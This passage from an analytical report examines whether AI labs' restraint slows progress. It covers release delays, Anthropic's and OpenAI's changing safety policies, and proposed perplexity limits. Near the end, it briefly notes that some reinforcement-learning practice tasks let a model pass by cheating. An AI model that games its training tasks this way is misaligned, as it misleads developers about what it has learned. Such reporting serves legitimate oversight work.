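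The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI found 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially rules on training with personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text models. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computers, poor support for local languages or a product that was not ready.

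The researchers had to infer these causes from outside the companies. A company that dislikes a regulation has a reason to blame it for a delay, and a delay can have several causes at once. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed any release, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had been in effect for only the last ten months of the study, and regulators could not yet enforce them.

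Very few of these delays involved the most capable model in the world. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on the ECI. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic did not offer Claude 3 Opus there through its web app. But European developers could use the model through Anthropic's API from the same day as Americans.

The restriction in that case was too weak to test whether withholding a model slows development. Throughout the 71 days, a European lab could study Claude 3 Opus, build on it and collect its outputs, and American labs had full access. Anthropic lost some European subscribers for ten weeks but could still sell to the rest of its market. The delay also doesn't appear in the ECI, which dates a model from its first release anywhere. In a useful test, a company would cut off one group of developers completely while their competitors kept access,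 and GovAI would measure what each group built afterwards. GovAI's dataset records when people got access to models but doesn't measure how fast anyone developed new ones.

GovAI found that regional delays became less common over time, with none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. But in the same months, companies began offering some models only to selected organisations, including Claude Mythos, GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. In light of the US export controls of June 2026, GovAI suggested that American national security concerns might now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

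## Have informal norms of restraint lasted?

Most of the holds described so far responded to a danger in one model. In its early years, Anthropic seems to have practised a broader restraint. It avoided releasing anything better than what the public could already use, so that its rivals would feel less pressure to hurry. That norm lasted about two years at most. Labs still test models before release, restrict access to some of them and keep their methods secret, but they give up much less by doing so.

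### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and released it in March 2023. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which Anthropic published six days before the release, says the company had decided to put safety research on the model ahead of offering it to the public, and was now deploying it because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It adds that Anthropic generally did not publish research on improving capabilities "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

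The same document defends building powerful models. Anthropic thought that some safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It therefore wanted to work near the frontier without speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It did not promise to stay behind the frontier or set a limit on how close it would get.

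Amodei gave a blunter reason for the hold on a podcast in February 2026. He said the company had worried that releasing Claude would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reported. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He was describing events nearly four years old, and he had an interest in presenting Anthropic as careful. But Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* had already described a chief executive who expected fame and fortune from a release and feared its consequences. The remark about a narrowing gap also supports Amodei's account, because the quality of other companies' public models would hardly have mattered if Anthropic had only wanted to keep the model for safety research.

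Holding back Claude may have delayed the commercial race by roughly half a year, the time between Claude's training and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After that, keeping Claude private could no longer prevent a race. This estimate assumes Claude would have alarmed Google as much as ChatGPT did, which is far from certain for a product from a startup of about 50 people. Rivals may also have heard about Claude anyway. One participant in a later online debate guessed there was about a 30% chance that OpenAI built ChatGPT largely because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude, but nobody has published evidence for this.

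### The dispute over Claude 3

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said that its largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". This surprised some people who followed the company closely, because they believed it had promised never to release a model that led the frontier.

The strongest testimony came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. He said Amodei had given him the impression that Anthropic was committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then said he had come away with the same understanding after talking with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. Gwern recalled that Anthropic would invest heavily and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would release only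 its second-best models and wait for somebody else to move first. A critic of the company later reported that another early investor had the same impression.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher who joined Anthropic in 2023, disagreed. He said that Anthropic's staff had certainly talked about thinking carefully before releases, but that he had always understood these as general thoughts about strategy, not commitments. He attributed the confusion to an honest miscommunication that grew as people repeated it. Another participant replied that a different Anthropic employee had confidently described the understanding as widespread in 2022. Hubinger, who had seen that employee's words in private, thought the participant was misdescribing them.

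The important conversations were private, and neither Moskovitz nor Gwern produced notes or a recording. Moskovitz's original comment has been deleted and survives in other people's quotations. The remaining public evidence is suggestive but vague. In a 2023 interview, Amodei said that Anthropic had been "relatively responsible" because it had not caused the acceleration of the previous winter. In another, he said that the company shouldn't be "racing ahead" and should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. By contrast, a leaked pitch to investors predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

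Gwern saw no contradiction between the pitch and the promise he remembered, because a lab can be far ahead and still hold back its best model. Others doubted that a company would raise billions of dollars on a plan to sell inferior products.

Two people talked to Amodei separately and came away with the same understanding, which is fairly good evidence that he said something like it, but weaker evidence that he meant it as binding. Claude 1 and Claude 2 were both weaker than GPT-4, as Gwern's account would predict, but Anthropic may have been unable to build anything better. Anthropic's critics also argued that, whatever Amodei said, the company must have known what people believed, that it gained employees and goodwill from the belief, and that it should have corrected it.

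Some of Anthropic's defenders argued that Claude 3 complied with the norm. Opus did much better than GPT-4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, but not on most other tests, and it did worse than OpenAI's updated GPT-4 of November 2023. Epoch AI's index only partly supports the defenders. Opus took first place from GPT-4 on the index, but other labs learn little from a model that arrives a year later with a small improvement.

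One commenter went further and argued that the release might slow the field. If only OpenAI had a model of GPT-4's quality, it could charge high prices and attract most of the investment, whereas several equal rivals would split the investment and earn lower profits. Later events give this argument little support, because investors have funded several frontier labs at once.

Anthropic no longer stays behind the frontier, whatever it intended in 2022. Claude Fable 5 set the record on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, and Fable 5.2 beat it by more than 11 points in November. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, which briefly kept its best model from the public, but the company's reason was the model's skill at hacking.

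### What happened to the written policies

Written policies are easier to check than remembered conversations because anyone can compare the old text with the new. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed theirs to take account of less careful rivals.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous models, to let it adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents less harm once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

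Critics object that such a clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. If several labs adopted it, one bad release could lower the protections at all of them, even if each stayed slightly above the offender. The clause also gives a careless developer less reason to fear being the only one with weak protections. However, OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment gives outsiders a chance to object, which they don't have when a company abandons an unwritten norm.

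Anthropic made a larger change. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to pause if its safety measures did not keep up with its models' abilities. Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that pledge with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", which set out goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

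Anthropic argued that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued without strong protections, those others would set the pace, and the careful developers could no longer do safety research on the best models. This is the strongest form of the replacement argument, and the catch-up figures support part of it. The median time for another lab to match a new record has been about 90 days, so a lab that paused for longer would usually lose its lead.

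The same figures suggest that Anthropic will seldom have to pause under the new rule. If three months doesn't count as a significant lead, few labs have had a significant lead since GPT-4. The openly hostile essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls the old pledge the only commitment in the policy that bound the company, and notes that Anthropic was worth around $4 billion when it made the pledge. At its stock market listing in November 2026, the company was worth about 375 times as much. The essay is right that a company has more to lose by keeping a promise to stop as it grows.

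An earlier change had caused a similar dispute. Anthropic had promised to define its safeguards for each level of danger before training models at the level below, and critics said it later dropped this promise without properly admitting it. One journalist who made the accusation in 2025 added a clarification after publication. Anthropic did not highlight the change on its page of policy changes, but discussed it in a marked-up document linked from that page.

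The companies have still slowed some of their work even as their policies have weakened. OpenAI slowed development of Astra in August 2026 because its framework required this for a model that might have "critical" abilities. In November, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to improve security. Both measures affected development inside the labs, whereas the norm against advancing the frontier applied only to public releases.

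### Appeals for shared restraint

If a lab fears that rivals will replace it when it stops, the natural remedy is for all of them to slow down together. Several people at the leading labs proposed this in the autumn of 2026. On 6 September, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind*, an essay arguing that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) well enough to keep scaling at full speed. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that OpenAI had shipped GPT-6 Astra three days earlier. The same day, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was getting 3.1 days of work from AI agents for every day of human work.

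Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's report, he wanted companies to agree on shared safety standards and limit how fast AI could advance without checks. His plan called for outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that. Elon Musk also appeared to agree, as Clubic's *OpenAI : voici comment l'entreprise veut freiner le développement de l’IA* reported. Employees made their own appeal in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*.

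Evaluators inside a lab can tell outsiders how fast it is progressing, which would help with the measurement problems described earlier, but they don't slow it down. Only the other two parts of Amodei's plan would do that, and both depend on agreement from others. When Anthropic sold shares, it stated in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Companies have legal reasons to be cautious in a prospectus, but an investor who read that sentence would not have expected Anthropic to slow down alone.

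On 29 September Donald Trump and six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its measures cover how companies manage danger and do not limit how quickly they may improve their models. Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

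These appeals did not reduce the number of new models, which came out faster in October and November than earlier in the year. But this is not a fair test of an agreement to slow down, because none existed and the labs had trained most of those models before the appeals.

### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to take their models beyond a certain point until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Earlier appeals had not given labs a number they could use to set a limit. Pachocki tried to supply one by suggesting that developers measure that point mainly by perplexity, the measure of prediction error that the Brown students used to compare their copy of GPT-2 with the original.

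OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better. Anyone can convert the figure back into a typical probability for the correct token:

typical probability = e^(−log-perplexity)

The table applies this to Pachocki's figures, assuming that he uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Abilities Pachocki links with this level |
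|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | At least 45% | Transformative abilities in computer security and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | New abilities that nobody can yet name |

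A rise from 40% to 47% applies to every token, so its effect compounds. Over a passage of 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 gives the correct text a probability about three million times (e^15) higher than a model at 0.91. The next window is about as far below 0.76 as GPT-4 was below GPT-3.5.

Pachocki thinks this measure will stay useful when benchmarks go out of date, and that it could reveal a danger other measures miss. He wrote that as soon as 2027, AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pre-training, much as OpenAI's model suddenly began solving open problems in mathematics. He doubts that safety research would speed up enough to keep pace. The perplexity of OpenAI's models already fell steeply in 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in computers, and less to automation.

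The proposal's most important feature for the pace of progress is that a lab that reached the limit would have to stop improving its models, whether or not it planned to release them. Pachocki also wants shared rules for testing such models to be ready by the time anyone, including a lab's own staff, first uses them. Agreements about releases would not cover development or internal use.

But a limit on perplexity would miss much of labs' recent progress. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The thezvi post points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Over the same period, OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index rose by more than 25 points. If the labs had agreed in 2023 to stop just below GPT-4's perplexity, OpenAI could have made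 nearly all of that progress without breaking the agreement. Pachocki does say that the limits should rest on "perplexity and other measurements", but the latter would have to cover reinforcement learning.

Perplexity is also hard to compare between labs. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 bytes equally well, with a total prediction error of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, dividing the error by the number of tokens gives log-perplexities of 0.80 and 1.00. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by the number of bytes instead, which would remove this difference. A similar problem may affect OpenAI's own graph, because GPT-4o splits text differently from GPT-4, and it is unclear whether the figures are adjusted for this.

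The choice of text matters too. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of their training. Most rivals don't have that code, and a model trained mainly on prose would do badly on it for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A lab close to the limit could stay within it by training on less code, though its model would be worse at programming.

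Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. If it were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, but if it were 0.70, the same fall would remove two-fifths. Equal drops in perplexity could therefore correspond to increasingly large gains in ability as models approach that minimum.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not propose a figure for the first limit or a date for adopting it. He wants labs to reach a concrete safety milestone before they cross the limit, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Reuters observed that he did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to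 Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Without those details, a lab could not know when it had to stop or when it could start again.

Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and set limits on. Another METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought a perplexity limit would be better than a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computers more efficiently. Microsoft, which has access to OpenAI's test code and splits text the same way, published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model. The company supported sharing figures, which is a much smaller step than accepting a ceiling. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the proposal.

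### Which practices survived

Staying behind the frontier is the only one of these practices that labs have clearly abandoned. It was also the one aimed most directly at the pace of the field, and probably the most expensive, because a company that follows it never sells the best product. No written rule required it, so Anthropic never had to announce that it had stopped. The practice could have delayed the field by at most about half a year, the period before ChatGPT's release.

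Testing before release has lasted, and outside evaluators and governments now take part. It mostly changes when customers get a model. It can slow research when a lab moves people to testing, as Anthropic did to prepare Fable 5. It can also slow research when staff have to wait for tests before using a model themselves, though that wait was only a day for Mythos Preview.

Restricted access has returned in a stronger form. OpenAI opened GPT-2 and GPT-3 to the public gradually, while in 2026 several companies offered their most powerful security models only to chosen organisations. A lab can charge those organisations high prices and keep using the model itself, so restricting access is easier than withholding the model entirely. It probably affects the pace of progress mainly by making it harder for developers that rely on distillation to copy the model.

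Labs have become much more secretive about research, and this is the practice most likely to have slowed other developers. For GPT-3, Cottier's rough guess was that withholding the papers would have delayed others by about six months. Unlike staying behind the frontier, secrecy also protects a company's lead, so safety and competitive motives are hard to separate. In 2023 Anthropic said it withheld capabilities research to avoid speeding up progress, while OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it left the details out of its GPT-4 report.

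An agreement to slow down would require labs to give up some of this secrecy, because they can't check that others are keeping to a shared limit without knowing how far those labs have progressed. Pachocki acknowledged that his figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but decided that shared safety measures justified the disclosure. Anthropic had not published comparable figures by the end of November. thezvi explains that securities law may have made publishing them risky for a company that had just sold shares, at least until its quiet period ends on 14 December.

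## Under what conditions would restraint delay the whole field?

The holds of 2026 were too short, and the capability indexes too noisy, to show directly whether restraint slows the field. A simple model can at least show what would have to be true for it to do so. The model is this report's own, and nobody has tested it. It has one formula for each frontier:

delay to the public frontier = the length of the hold, or the time until a rival releases an equal model, whichever is shorter

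delay to the internal frontier = the length of the hold × the share of the field's pace that depended on the release

How far a hold delays the field depends on the share of the field's usual progress that comes from the release. This share includes everything labs would have gained from the release, such as a demonstration to learn from, outputs to copy and revenue to spend on computers. If the share is 10%, the field moves at 90% of its usual pace during the hold and is 10 days behind after 100 days. In the invented case of Alder and Birch, a six-month hold delayed the whole field by three months, so the share was 50%. The share could be negative if the withholding lab used the computers it freed to do more research than everyone else lost.

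The model leaves out a good deal. It treats the share as constant, although lost revenue would take months to affect the supply of computers. It also assumes that the field never makes up the lost time.

### Six-month holds by one lab, several labs or all of them

If one leading American lab held back its best model for six months, the public would get an equal model about three months late, because another lab has typically needed 90 days to match a new record. For the rest of the six months, the first lab would lose customers without keeping that level of capability from anyone.

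If all the leading American labs held back their models for six months, the public would wait until the hold ended or a developer outside the group released a comparable model. Open-weight developers, mostly Chinese, have followed the leaders by four to ten months, so the public delay would be four to six months. A one-year hold would still delay the public by no more than ten months, unless the followers had relied heavily on American releases.

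If every developer took part, the public would wait the full six months, because nobody could end the wait early. A Fudan University analysis of Anthropic's policy proposals relays the view that a meaningful slowdown needs well-resourced labs in different countries to act under the same conditions. In practice, that means labs in both the United States and China.

The delay to the internal frontier is less certain because most of the loss may stop once a rival releases an equal model that other labs can learn from. The table therefore gives ranges. The higher figure in each range applies the formula to all six months, and the lower figure applies it only until an equal model appears.

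| Who holds for six months | First equal model from anyone else | Public delay | Internal delay if the share is 2% | If it is 10% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One leading US lab | After about 3 months | About 3 months | 2 to 4 days | 9 to 18 days | 27 to 55 days |
| All leading US labs | After 4 to 10 months | 4 to 6 months | 2 to 4 days | 12 to 18 days | 37 to 55 days |
| All developers | None during the hold | 6 months | 4 days | 18 days | 55 days |

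The share probably rises as more labs join. When one lab holds back, its closest rivals are usually working on similar models already, as OpenAI was when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. A share of 2% seems more plausible in that case than 30%, unless the release is one like o1 that might redirect other labs' research. If all the leading American labs hold back, the followers lose the best models they could copy from, and customers have no better model to switch to, so the whole field may earn less. A share of 10% or more is more plausible in that case. These figures are judgements, and the evidence on the separate channels is too thin to support estimates.

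The share also depends on the kind of progress. Zach Stein-Perlman points out in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that if labs learn mainly from training, they can still learn how to build stronger models when only deployment stops. Mathematics fits this description well because a lab can check a model's answers without customers. Developers of AIs that book travel or drive cars, however, have to test them in real conditions to find failures they can learn from, as Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Withholding these systems would remove some of the experience developers need to improve them.

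The share would have to be about 17% for a six-month hold to set the internal frontier back by even one month, and about 47% to set it back by 2.8 months, roughly the gap at which a single model would stand out on the ECI.

In the longest hold of 2026, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for 63 days. OpenAI released a roughly comparable model after 16, so the public delay was about 16 days. By the same arithmetic, the internal delay would be at most one day if the share was 2%, six days at 10% and 19 days at 30%. OpenAI's quick release suggests the true figure was near the bottom of that range.

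### Pauses in training

The effect of a training pause doesn't depend on this unknown share, because the pause stops part of the work itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026.

| Lab | What stopped | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning | From April | About a month |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Announced on 18 August | Two weeks |
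| OpenAI | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Start date not published |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk practice tasks for unreleased models | Summer; most training back by 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Start of pre-training for the next frontier model | Moved from November to January | At least six weeks |

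None of these pauses stopped a whole company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued while the company's largest run was on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the largest run restarted on 28 August and that some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its practice tasks, and the staff responsible for the tasks spent the month testing and repairing them, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

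OpenAI's September pause was shorter but went further in limiting the company's own use of its models. The Tribune quotes OpenAI as saying that on 1 October it resumed both reinforcement learning and internal inference, which means running the models for its own purposes. Its researchers therefore lost at least some of the help they normally get from their best models, which they would have kept during a hold on release.

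Pausing training slows a lab much more per day than holding back a release. Even if OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses stopped all progress at the company, they delayed it by only 25 days. At the field's usual pace of 15 ECI points a year, that is about one point, too little for the index to detect. If 10% of a release delay carries over to the internal frontier, a lab would have to hold back a release for 250 days to cause the same delay.

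A pause at one lab doesn't necessarily slow the field. It directly delays the internal frontier only if that lab is in front, and then by no more than the length of its lead. Both of OpenAI's pauses were much shorter than the 47 days that another lab has typically needed to come within a point of a new record. Outsiders don't know which lab had the best internal model at the time. If it was OpenAI, the pauses could have delayed the frontier by nearly their full length. If it was Anthropic, they would have delayed the frontier only by depriving Anthropic of whatever it would have learned from OpenAI.

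Amodei made a similar comparison when he explained Anthropic's delay. He said six weeks is substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Six weeks is a little under half the median time that a rival has needed to match a record, so if Anthropic had a typical lead, it could lose six weeks and still be ahead.

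### How much of a pause do labs recover?

A lab that pauses for a month will not always end up a month behind. Its suppliers keep delivering chips, its staff keep having ideas, and other researchers keep publishing. The effect on the lab is roughly:

lasting delay = length of the pause × share of development that stopped × (1 − share recovered later)

If a two-week pause stops half of a lab's development and the lab later recovers half of the loss, the lasting delay is three and a half days.

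Stein-Perlman describes two extremes for what happens when a lab resumes work after a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and the lab jumps to where it would have been without the pause. In the other, the lab continues at its old rate from where it stopped and never makes up the time. He thinks the truth is "somewhere in the middle" but doesn't know where.

Whether a lab could catch up after a pause depends partly on whether progress comes from computing power or knowledge. To separate the two, Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker a model of GPT-4's size would have been if somebody had trained it in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good, computing power mattered most, and a lab that kept collecting chips during a pause could catch up by starting a bigger run. If it would have been much weaker, developers in 2018 lacked knowledge, and a lab can recover the lost time only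 if it can get such knowledge without large training runs. Stein-Perlman argues that some of it comes only from those runs, because a very large run goes better if the lab has done one a tenth of the size the year before. He also expects a pause to weaken the feedback from AI progress to further progress, through research tools, revenue and investment. For both reasons, he considers full recovery unrealistic.

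Stein-Perlman was writing about long limits on computing power. A pause of a few weeks may be easier to make up for, because researchers can use the time to analyse old results, prepare data and run small experiments. This may have happened at OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August, when the company's largest run was still on hold. But the number of experiments doesn't measure how much researchers learned, and they may have run many small ones because they couldn't run a large one.

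A pause can also improve the training that follows. During its April freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the practice tasks in its training mix for problems, including being broken or letting a model pass by cheating. It put them back only after fixing them. A model learns little of value from a broken task, so the fixes probably made later training more productive and made up for some of the lost month, although Anthropic published no estimate of how much.

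The permanent changes that a lab makes during a pause could slow it more than the pause itself. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. If a lab can't get more computers, that leaves about a sixth less for the work itself, so 12 weeks of monitoring would set the affected work back as much as a complete two-week stop. OpenAI also wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research from the stronger security. Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and running models. Losing them from that work may slow the next model for longer than the six-week delay does.

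### The overhang objection

Some critics of slowing AI accept that a pause works for a while but worry about what happens when it ends. If chips and ideas pile up unused, a lab might then make a year's progress in a few months, giving society less time to react than if nobody had paused. This unused potential is called an overhang. As an example from another field, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) attributes the web's rapid spread to things that were already in place, such as the computers and modems people had bought for other reasons.

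Sam Altman has long argued that companies should release AI in steps, so that people and institutions can adapt to each one before the next. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called it "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop the creation of AI far beyond human ability. They wrote that the cost of building it falls each year and more groups are trying, so even a global surveillance regime might not be enough to stop it. But they suggested that the leading developers could agree to limit how much capability grows each year.

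After the security incidents of summer 2026, Altman put more weight on limiting the pace of development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* quotes him as saying that labs may have to pace development to allow "enough time for society to harden" around new capabilities. This is compatible with gradual deployment, because slower development followed by prompt release gives the public small steps with more time between them.

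The argument for gradual deployment is a stronger objection to holding back releases than to slowing development. Suppose a lab releases nothing for six months, keeps working, and then releases its newest model. At the field's usual pace, the public would get 7.5 ECI points of progress at once. If the lab were progressing 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic, the jump would be about 14 points, nearly a year's progress at the usual pace. This kind of overhang doesn't depend on any catching up, because the lab has already built the model. The lab can reduce the overhang by releasing the model in stages or by showing people what the model can do before they can use it.

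An overhang in training is less certain. Stein-Perlman argues that progress would speed up after a limit on computing power only if the limit ended suddenly or labs found a way around it, and only if they could then catch up with where they would have been. A limit could end suddenly if it expired on a fixed date, a court struck it down, or politicians repealed it after a rival country's breakthrough. A limit that rises gradually avoids much of the problem. He also thinks the overhang objection plainly doesn't apply to some ways of slowing AI, such as reducing the spread of ideas or making computing power more expensive.

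Restricting releases works partly by reducing the spread of ideas. A rival that lacks an idea can't build up unreleased progress from it, though it may advance quickly once the withholding lab reveals the idea.

A lab that fully caught up after a pause would have the same capability on the same date as if it had never paused. The pause would be harmful overall only if the rush to catch up did more harm than the quiet period did good. Safety researchers learn more from strong models than from weak ones, so Stein-Perlman expects time to be most valuable when AI is close to being dangerous. A pause long before that point could therefore be worse than no pause if it led to a rush through the dangerous levels, whereas a pause at that point would add time when researchers could use it best.

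Today's labs may also have less unused potential than the objection assumes. They already put most of their computing budgets into research and compete for more chips. A lab that is short of chips can't later recover the computing time it loses during a pause. It can use new chips delivered during the pause, but a few weeks' deliveries would not support a leap in capability. The objection is therefore weak against the pauses of 2026 but stronger against a pause of several years, because companies would keep building data centres during that time.

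### Restraint by one lab, and the value of small delays

Many people who want slower progress still doubt that a lab should slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition, which Axios reports cites "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no single lab can ease off. Katja Grace, an AI researcher who favours considering a slowdown, described in TIME the common fear that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one may control the future.

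Anthropic made much the same argument when it dropped its pledge to pause. A lab that held back would also lose influence, because the lab with the best model attracts customers and researchers, and governments are more likely to ask for its advice.

How much influence a lab gives up depends on how long it pauses. Judging by the catch-up figures, a leading lab could probably pause for several weeks and keep its lead, but would usually lose it after six months. The argument also assumes that the lab's rivals are less careful. By autumn 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had paused training for safety reasons, which made this assumption weaker for the leading American labs than for a developer that had never done so. Anthropic distinguishes between decisions a company can make alone and pacing across the field, which needs governments and other labs.

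In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) disputes the idea that somebody will always build a valuable technology if others refrain. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning, without any explicit agreement. She also argues that a careful lab can reduce the danger even if it loses the race, because its rivals can use some of its safety research.

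Grace's examples show that people sometimes hold back despite economic pressure. They are less useful for predicting what happens when one AI lab stops, because several companies were already building similar models by 2026. No vaccine maker had a competitor only 16 days behind it that was free to sell a comparable product. Her point about safety research fits the AI industry better, as long as the careful lab publishes what it learns and its rivals choose to use it.

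Grace also objects to treating a temporary delay as worthless. She suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to assume that any force above zero is overwhelming, so that if nobody can stop AI forever, stopping it for a while must achieve nothing. In reality, she says, the amounts involved are often finite. On this view, the 18 days of delay that a six-month hold might produce at a share of 10% still have some value, which has to be weighed against the hold's downsides.

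The answer depends on what people do with the time a delay gives them. A two-week delay could prevent an accident if a lab needs two more weeks to finish a security system, but it will make almost no difference if the lab needs ten years to learn how to control its models. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued similarly about OpenAI's August pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She said pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes.

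OpenAI seems to have used its September pause in this way. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company tested its defences, found previously unknown flaws and fixed them before resuming training. Those repairs reduced a danger whether or not the pause delayed the field. Similarly, Anthropic's 63-day hold on Mythos Preview was worthwhile if software makers used the time to fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have found, even if the hold delayed the next generation of models by only a few hours.
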